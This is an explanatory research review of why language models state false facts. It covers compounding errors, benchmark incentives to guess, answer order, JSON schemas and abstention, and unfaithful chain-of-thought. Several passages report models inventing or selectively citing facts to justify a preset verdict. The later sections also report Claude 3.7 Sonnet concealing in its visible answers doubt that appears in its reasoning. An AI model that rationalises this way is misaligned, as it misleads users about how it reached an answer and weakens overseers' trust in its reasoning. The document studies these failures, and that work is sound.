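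The models' internal state showed some sign of a coming error before they had written anything. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal state of the tuned Qwen models just before the first token of a multiple-choice answer. Given the states before one right and one wrong answer, the classifier would identify the right one 64% of the time for the smallest model and 84% for the 9B model, where chance is 50%.

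### How the verdict shapes the reasons

Once "Yes" is in the text, the model no longer has to choose between "Yes" and "No". Yeom and colleagues describe an idealised case in which a model settles on an answer and then picks words to express it. For a question with two possible answers, their formula becomes

P(yes, after writing "Yes") ≥ γP / (γP + ε)

where P is the probability of a yes beforehand, γ is the chance that a model heading for yes writes "Yes", and ε is at least the chance that a model heading for no writes it anyway. Suppose P is 60%, γ is 95% and ε is 2%. The result is 0.57 / 0.59, or about 97%. The model has learned nothing new about any senator, but its probability for yes has risen from 60% to at least 97%.

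The next sentence then has to fit the verdict. In ordinary writing, a name follows "Yes, there was," and a model trained to continue text will usually supply one. The question has already mentioned the state and the university, so the easiest coherent continuation is a senator from that state who went to that university. A model can still reverse its verdict. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 admit its initial mistake and revise its answer in a limited number of cases.

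The best evidence that one error makes another more likely comes from Chakrabarti's long answers. A claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in the largest. Part of that difference arises because the ratio has a ceiling. In the smallest model, 74% of claims were false even after a true one, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.35. Odds, the chance of a false claim divided by the chance of a true one, have no such ceiling. A false claim multiplied the odds that the next one was false by about 1.4 in the smallest model and 2.4 in the largest, so the effect did grow with model size.

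It also didn't depend on random sampling. When Chakrabarti repeated the test on 32 prompts with greedy decoding, the ratio was above one for every model. It was 1.43 in the smallest model, peaked at 2.14 in a middle-sized one and was 1.79 in the largest. With so few prompts, the order of the middle values may be noise, but the rise with size looks less steady here than in the main result.

Accuracy also declined over the course of an answer. In one of the three sets of prompts, the share of false claims by the largest Qwen3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, rose from about 11% at the start of an answer to roughly 28% by the end. For the smallest model, the share rose from 63% to about 72%. The larger model got worse faster, but it was still far more accurate at the end than the smaller one was at the start.

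This pattern is a problem for software that looks for false claims by measuring a model's uncertainty. One common method, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose a tester samples ten statements about where Hale studied. If five name Bowdoin and five name Pennsylvania, H is 0.69, and the detector would probably flag the claim. If an earlier "Yes" pushes nine of the ten towards Pennsylvania, H falls to 0.33. The claim is no truer, but the detector is less likely to flag it.

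Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on those that started a run. The follow-up claims were also more common, at 10,900 compared with 2,858 first claims. The models' uncertainty about the next token rose sharply at the first false claim and fell halfway back within a single token, while their disagreement with a larger model took about three to five tokens to fall by half. A check against something outside the model could therefore still catch a false claim after the model's own uncertainty has fallen.

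The main ratios and the semantic entropy results come only from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Chakrabarti included Llama 3 and OLMo 3 in other parts of the work, such as the experiment that steered models away from errors. All of these models are small compared with commercial chatbots, and they ran with reasoning switched off. Chakrabarti used Claude with web search to judge which claims were false, and no person checked a sample of those judgments.

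### Why guessing pays

A model could avoid inventing a senator by saying "I don't know", but most tests reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues point out. A penalty for errors would change that. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, takes away k points for a wrong one and gives nothing for an abstention, meaning a reply that declines to answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

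p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero when p is greater than k / (1 + k). Without a penalty, a guessed birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, earns an average of 0.003 points. With a penalty of one point, it loses 0.995.

If yes and no are equally likely, a guessed verdict earns half a point on average when wrong answers carry no penalty, and breaks even when they carry a one-point penalty. A penalty that strongly discourages inventing a birthday therefore doesn't discourage guessing yes or no. The penalty would have to be three points before a model needed to be more than 75% sure to gain by answering.

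Kalai and colleagues illustrate the incentive with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

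This shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but not that they caused o4-mini to guess. The two models differ in many ways, and Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Training the same model twice, once with a penalty for errors and once without, would provide stronger evidence.

Some tests do penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one for the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and business. The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

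The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is not the share of answers that are wrong. The exact definition is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partially correct answers + questions not attempted)

It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so it excludes correct answers.

The difference is large for the best models. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67, with 79% of its answers correct. It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong and declined or partly answered the other 9%, which makes its hallucination rate about 57%. For its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 67.2% correct and a hallucination rate of 72.6% on the older questions. Fable 5.1 declined only 6.6% of those questions, while Claude Opus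 5 declined 12.2%.

The table compares these two models with two from 2025. Some of the percentages follow from the published figures and the definitions above.

| Model | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
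| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gave less than half as many wrong answers as Claude 4.1 Opus but had a higher hallucination rate, because it declined less often when it didn't have the answer. The newer questions are also harder, since Artificial Analysis removed the ones that had become too easy. The best current models make far fewer factual errors than those of a year earlier, but some still usually guess when they would do better to decline.

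Some models rarely give wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have hallucination rates of 4% at their best settings, so at most about 4% of their answers can have been wrong. But a model doesn't need much knowledge to get a low rate. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate on the older questions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. Jackson and colleagues pointed out that a model declining every question would have come fourth out of 36 on their main score in 2025.

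Artificial Analysis now also counts these results in its overall model ranking. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 10 of 100 points to accuracy on the 3,000 questions of v1.1 and another 5 to a low hallucination rate. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions correctly. If it declines to answer the rest, it scores 6 points for accuracy and all 5 for never hallucinating, or 11. If it guesses the rest and gets a quarter of them right, its accuracy rises to 70%, but its hallucination rate becomes 100%, and it scores only 7.

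These questions ask for a specific name, date or number, so they are more useful for studying the details in a justification than the verdict. But they ask for the detail directly and invite the model to decline. A user who asks whether a state ever had a senator from a certain university doesn't ask for a name or invite the model to decline, and the model may produce the senator's name only after it has said yes.

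## Do the order and format of the answer change the result?

Asking for reasons before the verdict helps a lot when a question takes several steps and the model hasn't already worked through them. If one or two facts settle the question, or if the model reasons before its visible answer, the order usually makes little difference. Format matters mainly because it can dictate the order, leave no room for reasons, or prevent the model from answering "unknown".

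### What each token can depend on

Suppose a user asks whether John P. Hale was a US senator in 1854. Hale represented New Hampshire from 1847 to 1853 and again from 1855 to 1865, so the answer is no. A model could give it in either order:

- Answer-first: "No. Hale served from 1847 to 1853 and again from 1855 to 1865."
- Reasons-first: "Hale served from 1847 to 1853 and again from 1855 to 1865. No."

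The sentences are the same, but the model has different text to work from when it writes each part.

| Token | Earlier text, answer-first | Earlier text, reasons-first |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | The question | The question and all four years |
| "1853" | The question, "No" and "1847" | The question and "1847" |
| "1855" | The question, "No" and the first term | The question and the first term |

When the answer comes first, the model has to recall both terms and identify the gap between them in a single pass. If it wrongly writes "Yes", the easiest justification to add is that Hale served from 1847 to 1865, which removes the gap. When the reasons come first, the model only has to compare 1854 with years already in the text. This order can help a model use facts it has learned, but it can't supply missing ones. A model that has learned the wrong dates will write those first and then correctly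 conclude from them that the answer is yes.

With v for the verdict, r for the reasons and q for the question, the two orders are two ways of splitting up the same probability:

Answer-first: P(v | q) × P(r | q, v)

Reasons-first: P(r | q) × P(v | q, r)

For an ideal model the two products would be equal, and so would the accuracy of the verdicts. But the probability of an opening "No" would then have to take into account every set of reasons the model might have written:

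P(v | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P(v | q, r), summed over all r

A real model has one pass to approximate this sum, which may be enough for a single well-known fact but often isn't for a question that takes several steps. A reasoning model can also use its intermediate work, even if its visible answer starts with yes or no.

### Little difference in fact-checking

Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, gave three models 500 real-world claims with evidence about each and asked whether the claims were true. The models gave a verdict and a short justification, once with the verdict first and once with the justification first. Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.7% with the verdict first and 72.5% with the justification first. Qwen3-8B, which had its reasoning mode on both times, scored 89.5% and 88.0%, respectively.

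Differences this small could be due to chance. If one order gets a question right and the other gets it wrong on a share d of n questions, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is roughly

1.96 × √(d / n)

With 500 claims and a d of 10%, the margin is 2.8 percentage points, as large as Llama's whole gain. Devasier also ran each test only once. The prompt included the evidence, so the models didn't need to recall anything, but they would need to if asked about a senator without documents.

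In another comparison, GPT-4 mostly did better when it answered before quoting evidence. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro label 300 items from each of five datasets and quote the passages that supported each label. The table shows how many labels were right.

| Dataset | Task | GPT-4, answer-first | GPT-4, reasons-first | Gemini, answer-first | Gemini, reasons-first |
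|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 89.7% | 86.1% | 88.5% | 87.4% |
| SciFact | Scientific claims | 87.0% | 83.3% | 83.7% | 84.1% |
| WikiAttack | Personal attacks in comments | 79.0% | 74.3% | 72.8% | 69.0% |
| Evidence Inference | Comparing treatments | 87.0% | 88.8% | 83.9% | 83.1% |
| HealthFC | Health claims | 83.5% | 78.3% | 80.9% | 81.9% |

Elbakian and Carton conclude that the order of the answer and reasons doesn't matter overall, although they report significant differences for GPT-4 on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC. GPT-4 did better with reasons first on only one dataset, and that result is the least reliable. Its 88.8% score covers only 179 of the 300 documents, apparently because the researchers left out replies that contained no valid quotation.

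The "reasons" here were quotations rather than steps in working out an answer. Choosing a passage first can also mislead a model if it chooses the wrong one. Elbakian and Carton found that wrong labels were more often linked to irrelevant quotations than to missing ones.

### Large drops on multi-step problems

The results are very different when the answer takes calculation. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,000 problems called ReasonOrderQA. Each problem hides sentences such as "The secret key X is 42" in a passage of about 1,000 tokens, then asks for the result of a formula such as (X + Y) × Z. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model that writes from left to right, got 91.8% right when it showed its work first and 29.4% when it had to answer first. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it got about 23% right when answering first.

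A newer model can fail in the same way. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The model was right in 20 out of 20 trials, and later in 100 out of 100, when a ten-line prompt told it to go through the situation, task, action and result. Jo then put the same instructions into a prompt of more than 60 lines from an interview-coaching product. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

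Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which pushed the model to give its conclusion first. In one trial, it wrote "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly worked out that the car had to be there. But the long prompt differed from the short one in many other ways, the experiment used only one question, and the model's extended thinking was off. The experiment shows that a model can leave a wrong answer uncorrected even after reasoning correctly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of order.

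These cases seem to differ from the fact-checking tests in two ways. One is how much intermediate work the question needs, since Llama lost little by answering first in Devasier's test even though it had no hidden reasoning. The other is whether the model has already done that work, as Qwen3-8B had. Sensitivity to order also varies between models given the same task. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, LLaVA was much more sensitive than another model.

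Some questions about officeholders take only a few steps to answer, while others take many. A model can tell whether Hale was a senator in 1854 by comparing that year with the dates of his two terms. It has to search through dozens of people to tell whether any New Hampshire senator attended a particular university, and GPT-4 did far better on questions of this kind when Zhang and colleagues told it to think step by step. Nobody appears to have published a study of questions about officeholders that compares answering first with explaining first and holds everything else constant.

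### Models that don't write from left to right

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blank positions and predicts all of them at once. It keeps the predictions it is most confident in, blanks out the rest and repeats the process. The model can therefore settle the answer after the rest of the text, even when the answer appears first.

Yu and colleagues tested such a model, LLaDA-8B, on ReasonOrderQA. They also tested a version that had to generate its tokens from left to right.

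| Model and method | Reasons-first | Answer-first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, left to right | 91.8% | 29.4% |
| LLaDA-8B, most confident tokens first | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| LLaDA-8B, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% |

LLaDA lost much less accuracy than Qwen by answering first. When LLaDA could settle tokens in any order, it settled the harder answers later. On average, it settled the answer to the simplest formula after about 10 of 256 steps and the answer to the hardest after about 203. This flexibility explains only part of the difference, because LLaDA also lost less accuracy than Qwen when it had to go from left to right. The delay didn't help with the hardest formula, which LLaDA got right once in 109 problems.

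Diffusion doesn't guarantee this resistance. Another diffusion model, Dream, lost far more accuracy than LLaDA on the school maths problems when it answered first. Its developers built it from an ordinary left-to-right model, and Yu and colleagues suspect that it inherited its sensitivity to order from that model. Qwen was far more accurate than LLaDA whenever it could show its work first, so a user who can choose the order has little reason to switch to LLaDA.

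On easier questions, such as those in Devasier's fact-checking test, LLaDA settles the verdict within the first few steps, whether the answer or the reasons come first. Its accuracy on that test was 86.2% answer-first and 89.0% reasons-first. When Devasier prevented it from settling the verdict until 90% of the justification was in place, accuracy fell to 71.9%. The model often had the right verdict early on but dropped it as mistakes built up in the justification. A simple yes-or-no question about an officeholder is probably closer to this test than to the arithmetic, so a diffusion model might well settle its verdict first and fit the reasons to it.

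Devasier also filled in the wrong verdict and had LLaDA write the justification around it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. In the other 56%, the justification supported the wrong verdict, using faulty logic in 37% of all cases and invented facts in 13%. The remaining 6% were unclassified. Another language model classified the justifications.

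One claim was that the Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on 26 October 2020, which is true. With "False" already in place, LLaDA wrote that the date was wrong and that she had been confirmed on 26 September. Its evidence contained no dates. The wrong date may have come from her nomination, which President Trump announced on 26 September.

### One word, free text or JSON

A model that gives a one-word reply, like one that answers first and then justifies, has to produce "Yes" or "No" from the question alone unless it reasons beforehand. The one-word reply contains no fabricated justification, but it also gives the reader nothing to check. GPT-4's "yes" about New Hampshire and the University of Pennsylvania was easier to expose because GPT-4 also named Hale, whom a reader could look up.

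A one-word answer is enough for some tasks. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, asked four small Qwen models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" in a single word, and between 81.6% and 94.6% of the labels were right. But on harder questions, accuracy can fall sharply when a model has no room to write out its reasoning. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave GPT-4o-mini 100 difficult maths problems. It got 60% right in free text and 10% when it had to submit each answer through a software function, because it then filled in the function's inputs without writing out any reasoning first.

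Free text leaves room for reasons, but unless the prompt specifies an order, the model may open with the verdict anyway. It is also awkward for a program to read. Developers therefore often ask for JSON, a text format with named fields:

`{"answer": "no", "reason": "Hale was out of office from 1853 to 1855."}`

Early tests made JSON look harmful, partly because of the order of the fields. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo did especially badly in JSON mode when asked to join the last letters of several words. Every reply put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered without working through the words. But JSON mode considerably improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's results on a medical diagnosis task, possibly because it limited the answers the model could give.

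More recent work suggests that the effect of requiring a format depends on the model. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on maths, science and logic questions, with answers in JSON and three other formats. The six open models scored 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points lower on average than in free text, even when no software enforced the format. Three of the four commercial models did slightly better with a format.

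Fan's results are surprising because one of those three models was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose accuracy on Fan's hard maths problems fell from 88.7% in free text to 52.5% in JSON. But Fan's JSON instructions were 1,774 characters long and required the known values, the approach and a verification of each step, and Haiku often ran out of tokens before finishing. Lee and colleagues used simpler formats with room for reasoning and an answer. In Fan's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost no accuracy, while GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points. Length alone does not explain GPT-4o-mini's loss, since it remained when the model had four times as many tokens.

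A short JSON reply to a yes-or-no question resembles Lee and colleagues' test more than Fan's, so it probably reduces a current commercial model's performance only a little. Where JSON does reduce performance, both studies found that the model could recover much of the loss by reasoning in free text and then converting the result to JSON. In one of Fan's comparisons, this raised Haiku's score from 54.3% to 82.0%. In Lee and colleagues' tests of open models, a separate formatting step significantly improved results for 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened them for two. Switching on the models' reasoning mode improved results for 43 combinations but worsened them for 11.

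### How a schema fixes the order

A schema lists the fields that a JSON reply must contain and the kind of value each can hold. A developer can describe the schema in the prompt and hope that the model follows it, or use constrained decoding to enforce it. Before the model picks each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid reply. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, a step known as masking, and rescales the rest:

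P_C(t) = P(t) / Z for an allowed token t, and 0 for any other

where Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens. If the schema lists "reason" and then "answer" and the software enforces that order, the only field name it allows after the opening brace is "reason". The model can't start the answer until it has finished the reason. With the fields reversed, it has to give its verdict before it can write any of the reasons, whatever the prompt tells it about thinking carefully.

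Programs normally treat two JSON objects as the same if only the order of their fields differs, so developers may not expect the order to matter. Some software has also changed the order. A post titled *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?* quotes Google's documentation at the time as saying that the Gemini API sorted fields alphabetically by default, which would put "answer" before "reason". In another forum post, *Output order in structured outputs*, a developer says the model filled in a "reasoning" field only after "primary_categories". When the developer renamed the field "explanation", it came first.

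According to Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, the API now keeps the schema's order for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Users quote OpenAI's documentation as saying that its outputs also follow the schema's order, but one user reports in *Structured output JSON reorder in playground* that OpenAI's testing page sometimes rearranged a schema when they saved it. The choice of setting matters too. According to OpenAI's *structured outputs* guide, the older JSON mode ensures only valid JSON, while Structured Outputs also ensures that the reply follows the schema.

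Diffusion models need a different method, because they fill several positions at once and two tokens that are valid separately may be invalid together. Earlier exact methods kept this manageable by fixing the order of the fields. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) allows any order. On a test of whether models call software functions correctly, it raised DiffusionGemma's accuracy from 37.27% to 81.56%.

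### Does masking make answers worse?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that masking has taken the blame for differences between prompts. They compared replies with and without masking while keeping the prompt and the required format the same, using eleven open models. For their JSON tests they put the "reason" field before "answer". They also prove that if the reasoning is fixed and the schema allows the right answer, masking can't reduce the chance of producing it. The probability of the right answer becomes

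P(right answer) / Z*

where Z* is the product of the Z values at each step of that answer. Since Z* can't be more than one, the result can't be smaller than the original probability.

The proof counts an answer as right only if it is in the required form. Suppose the right answer is "no", the schema allows only lower-case "yes" and "no", and a model without masking answers "yes" 40% of the time, "no" 25% and "No" 30%. Masking raises "no" to about 38%, as the proof predicts, but it also raises "yes" to about 62%. A person who accepts either spelling would then see the right answer 38% of the time, down from 55% without masking. Prompts that specify the exact spelling make this drop less likely.

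In the experiments, masking consistently matched or improved the scores, but many of the largest gains came from getting replies into the required format. Masking raised Gemma2-9B's score on school maths problems in JSON from 0% to 86.7%, but without it only 0.2% of the model's replies were in the required format. The researchers counted a reply as a failure if, for example, the model put otherwise valid JSON inside a code block. Qwen3-4B, which already followed the format 96.7% of the time, improved only from 85.3% to 88.3%.

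Limiting the possible answers helped more than enforcing the format alone. When Llama3-8B had to join the last letters of four names after reasoning in free text, forcing the answer into JSON left its accuracy at 53.6%, while allowing only four-letter answers raised it to 71.0%.

This kind of gain is unlikely for a plain yes or no. On the film reviews, restricting the models to "Positive" and "Negative" changed their accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, because they were already using those words. But when the prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative" and the software allowed only substitutes such as "Good" or "Disappointing", Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.4%, so the words in the prompt should match those in the schema.

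These models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the JSON was simple. Lee and colleagues also attribute most of the loss to the prompt, but they still found an average loss of 1.6 percentage points from masking, compared with 3.9 from asking for a format. With gpt-5.4-nano, one of the commercial models they tested, masking in formats other than JSON caused severe losses. Masking is therefore probably safe with a simple JSON schema, but developers should test it with the model they plan to use.

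### Valid JSON can hold a false reason

No schema can tell whether a sentence in a "reason" field is true. This reply follows a schema that requires a text reason and a yes or no:

`{"reason": "Senator John P. Hale of New Hampshire attended law school at the University of Pennsylvania.", "answer": "yes"}`

It repeats GPT-4's false claim about Hale, now with the reason first and every bracket in place.

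*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) measured this gap on 300 made-up restaurant orders. Four open models turned each order into JSON twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider's software also enforcing it. A program then compared the 2,400 replies with the correct orders.

| Model | Follows schema: prompt only | Follows schema: enforced | Correct order: prompt only | Correct order: enforced |
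|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 100% | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 100% | 31.3% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7% | 100% | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.7% | 100% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

When the schema was enforced, every reply followed it, but the share of correct orders hardly changed. In one case, a customer asked for a burger with pineapple, which wasn't on the menu, and Qwen3-30B accepted the order and listed pineapple as an extra. The scoring was strict, counting a wrong size as much as an invented ingredient, and the test used restaurant orders rather than questions about officeholders. But on any subject, a reply could follow the schema and still have the wrong content.

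A poorly designed schema can cause a fabrication. If it requires a name in a "senator" field, the model has to name someone even when no senator fits. Limiting the field to a list of real senators would rule out invented people, but it wouldn't prevent GPT-4's usual error, which was to name real senators and get their education wrong. The field needs to accept an empty value (`null` in JSON).

### Adding "unknown"

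A schema that allows only "yes" and "no" can make a model give a definite answer when it is uncertain. Suppose that, without masking, a model would give "yes" a probability of 30%, "no" 20% and "unknown" 50%. If the schema leaves out "unknown", Z is 0.5, and the probabilities become 60% for "yes" and 40% for "no". Under greedy decoding the model will answer "yes", and the reply won't show that "unknown" had been the most likely answer. Nguyen and colleagues' proof assumes that the schema allows the right answer, so it doesn't apply here if the right answer was "unknown".

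Models differ a lot in how often they answer "I don't know" when allowed to. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions and gave them that option. The last column leaves out the "I don't know" replies.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right when it gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 19% | 10% | 79% |
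| Phi-4-mini | 61% | 38% | 1% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 44% | 42% | 24% |

DeepSeek-7B answered "I don't know" most often, yet when it did answer yes or no, it was wrong about three times out of four, which is worse than guessing at random. A model that abstains often can therefore still be unreliable when it answers. Phi-4-mini rarely chose "I don't know", although it got more than a third of the questions wrong. Neergaard and colleagues didn't run the same questions without the "I don't know" option, so their results can't show how many wrong answers it prevented or how many right ones it replaced.

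Earlier conversation can change how often a model answers "I don't know". Some trials included up to 20 turns before the question to try to push the model towards the wrong answer. As these conversations got longer, Qwen2.5-7B gave fewer right answers and also answered "I don't know" less often, while Phi-4-mini gave that answer more often.

Li's restaurant schema also had a third option, "needs_clarification", meant for orders of items that weren't on the menu. With the schema enforced, GPT-OSS 120B got all 30 of these orders right, Qwen3-30B got 40% right and Gemma 2 2B got none. Across the four models, 51.7% of the replies accepted an order for an item that didn't exist. A third option lets models abstain, but the weaker models often didn't use it.

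A model can also abstain when the text it is given contains the answer. Some of Elbakian and Carton's datasets had a "no information" label. In one SciFact example, GPT-4 chose this label and quoted nothing, although the document contained a sentence that contradicted the claim. When the researchers gave it only that sentence, it chose the right label.

The prompt should therefore define "unknown". It could mean that the model can't recall the facts, or that a supplied document doesn't contain them. The difference matters especially for questions about whether anyone fits a description. If a model recalls five of New Hampshire's senators and none of them went to the University of Pennsylvania, it has reason to answer "unknown" but not "no".

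### Designing the question

For a model that doesn't reason before it replies, the safest choice is to ask for the relevant facts first and the verdict last. The evidence for this is strong when the answer takes several steps, because models did much worse when they answered first, but weak when the question depends on a single fact, because some models then did slightly better answering first. With a reasoning model, the order of the visible reply probably matters much less, but the direct evidence in these comparisons comes from one small model on one fact-checking test.

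If a program needs to read the reply, a short schema is better than a long one. For the New Hampshire question, the reply might look like this:

`{"senator": null, "reason": "I can't recall a New Hampshire senator who studied there.", "answer": "unknown"}`

The developer should check the raw output to confirm that the fields arrive in the intended order. Reports of rearranged fields come mainly from individual developers, but the check is worthwhile because a model writes from left to right, so each field can draw only on the ones before it. There is good evidence that enforcing the schema makes replies easier to read, but little reason to expect it to make their facts more accurate. If a small model struggles with JSON, two studies give solid support for letting it reason in free text and converting the result afterwards, though they tested maths, science and logic questions rather than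 questions about officeholders.

A schema that allows neither "unknown" nor an empty name can force a model to give a false answer. The argument for allowing them rests mostly on this logic. How much these options reduce fabrication in practice is uncertain and will depend on the model.

None of these comparisons used questions about officeholders, so anyone who plans to ask many of them should first try both orders on a sample. The sample should include some questions whose correct answer is yes and some whose correct answer is no, and the tester should score the reasons separately from the verdicts. A few hundred questions would be enough to detect a drop as large as Qwen2.5-7B's on arithmetic. If the two orders produce different verdicts on 10% of the questions, measuring the difference in accuracy to within one percentage point would take about 3,800 questions.

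## When the reasons come first, do they decide the answer?

A model that writes its reasons first can base its answer on them, but it may not. One answer may already be more likely when the model starts writing, and the model may then select or invent facts to support it. This is called post-hoc rationalisation. Researchers call written reasoning unfaithful when it misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

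### Asking a question both ways round

A tester can look for rationalisation without access to a model's internal activity by asking two questions that must have opposite answers. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues built 4,834 such pairs for *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2026). Each pair compares two things and then swaps them, as in "Was film A released later than film B?" and "Was film B released later than film A?" A model that answers yes to both, or no to both, has given contradictory answers.

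The questions cover 29 sets of facts, including book lengths, the locations of US counties, and the birth and death dates of historical figures, but not the dates when officeholders took office. The researchers chose fairly obscure subjects and used a language model to remove ambiguous pairs. They told each model to think step by step before answering, and asked it every question ten times at temperature 0.7.

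In a separate example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning switched on, answered questions about two Indian films, *Taal* and *Puratchikkaaran*. It said yes in all 25 runs when asked whether *Taal* came out later, and in 23 of 25 when asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* did. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but its date for *Puratchikkaaran* varied, with one answer giving 1990 and another 2013.

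The model apparently didn't have the date. When the researchers asked for it directly with reasoning off, it replied that it had no specific information. With reasoning on, it gave years ranging from 1987 to 2013. It expressed doubt in about a third of its intermediate work on the two questions, but never in the visible answers.

To decide which pairs to count as unfaithful, the researchers compared the model's accuracy on the two questions. Their main condition is easier to see in terms of yes answers. Let a be the share of yes answers to one question and b the share to the other. A consistent model has a + b = 1 even when it is unsure, because a 70% chance of yes to one question should mean a 30% chance of yes to the other. A pair can count as unfaithful only if

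|a + b − 1| ≥ 0.5

This means that at least 15 of the 20 answers, ten to each question, are the same. For the two films, a + b was 1.92.

The model must also lean the same way on the whole group of similar questions, such as all those about which film came out later. Half the right answers in each group are yes. A pair with too many yes answers therefore counts only if the model answers yes to at least 55% of the group, and a pair with too many no answers counts only if it answers yes to at most 45%. This reduces the effect of chance, because a model that answered yes or no at random with equal chance would give 15 or more matching answers on about 4% of pairs but would almost never lean by five percentage points across a whole group.

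### An illustration with two senators

The same test would work for dates of taking office. John P. Hale first became a senator in 1847, and Salmon P. Chase of Ohio in 1849. The replies and counts below are made up.

| Question | Right answer | Typical reply | "Yes" in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Hale first become a senator before Chase did? | Yes | Hale took office in 1847 and Chase in 1849. Yes. | 9 |
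| Did Chase first become a senator before Hale did? | No | Chase took office in 1845 and Hale in 1847. Yes. | 7 |

Each reply looks sound on its own, because the verdict follows from the dates. But the two replies give start dates for Chase's term that are four years apart. Here a + b is 1.6, so the pair would count as unfaithful if the model also tended to answer yes to other questions about who took office first. A tester can see the contradiction without any records, but would need them to find out which date is false.

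The questions need the word "first" because Hale returned to the Senate in 1855. Without it, a model could defend answering yes to both by counting his later term in the second question. The tester should also avoid senators who took office on the same day, because "no" would then be right both times. The test requires a comparison that can be reversed, so it can't be applied in this form to the question about New Hampshire and the University of Pennsylvania.

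### Rates by model

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 leading models and one base model, Llama 3.1 70B. The last column shows how often another language model judged that the tested model had changed or selectively reported facts in the pairs that counted as unfaithful.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Of these, facts changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 67% |
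| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 76% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | 3.25% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | 88% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 68% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% | 92% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% | 92% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 reasoning tokens | 0.25% | 78% |
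| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 reasoning tokens | 0.04% | 100% |

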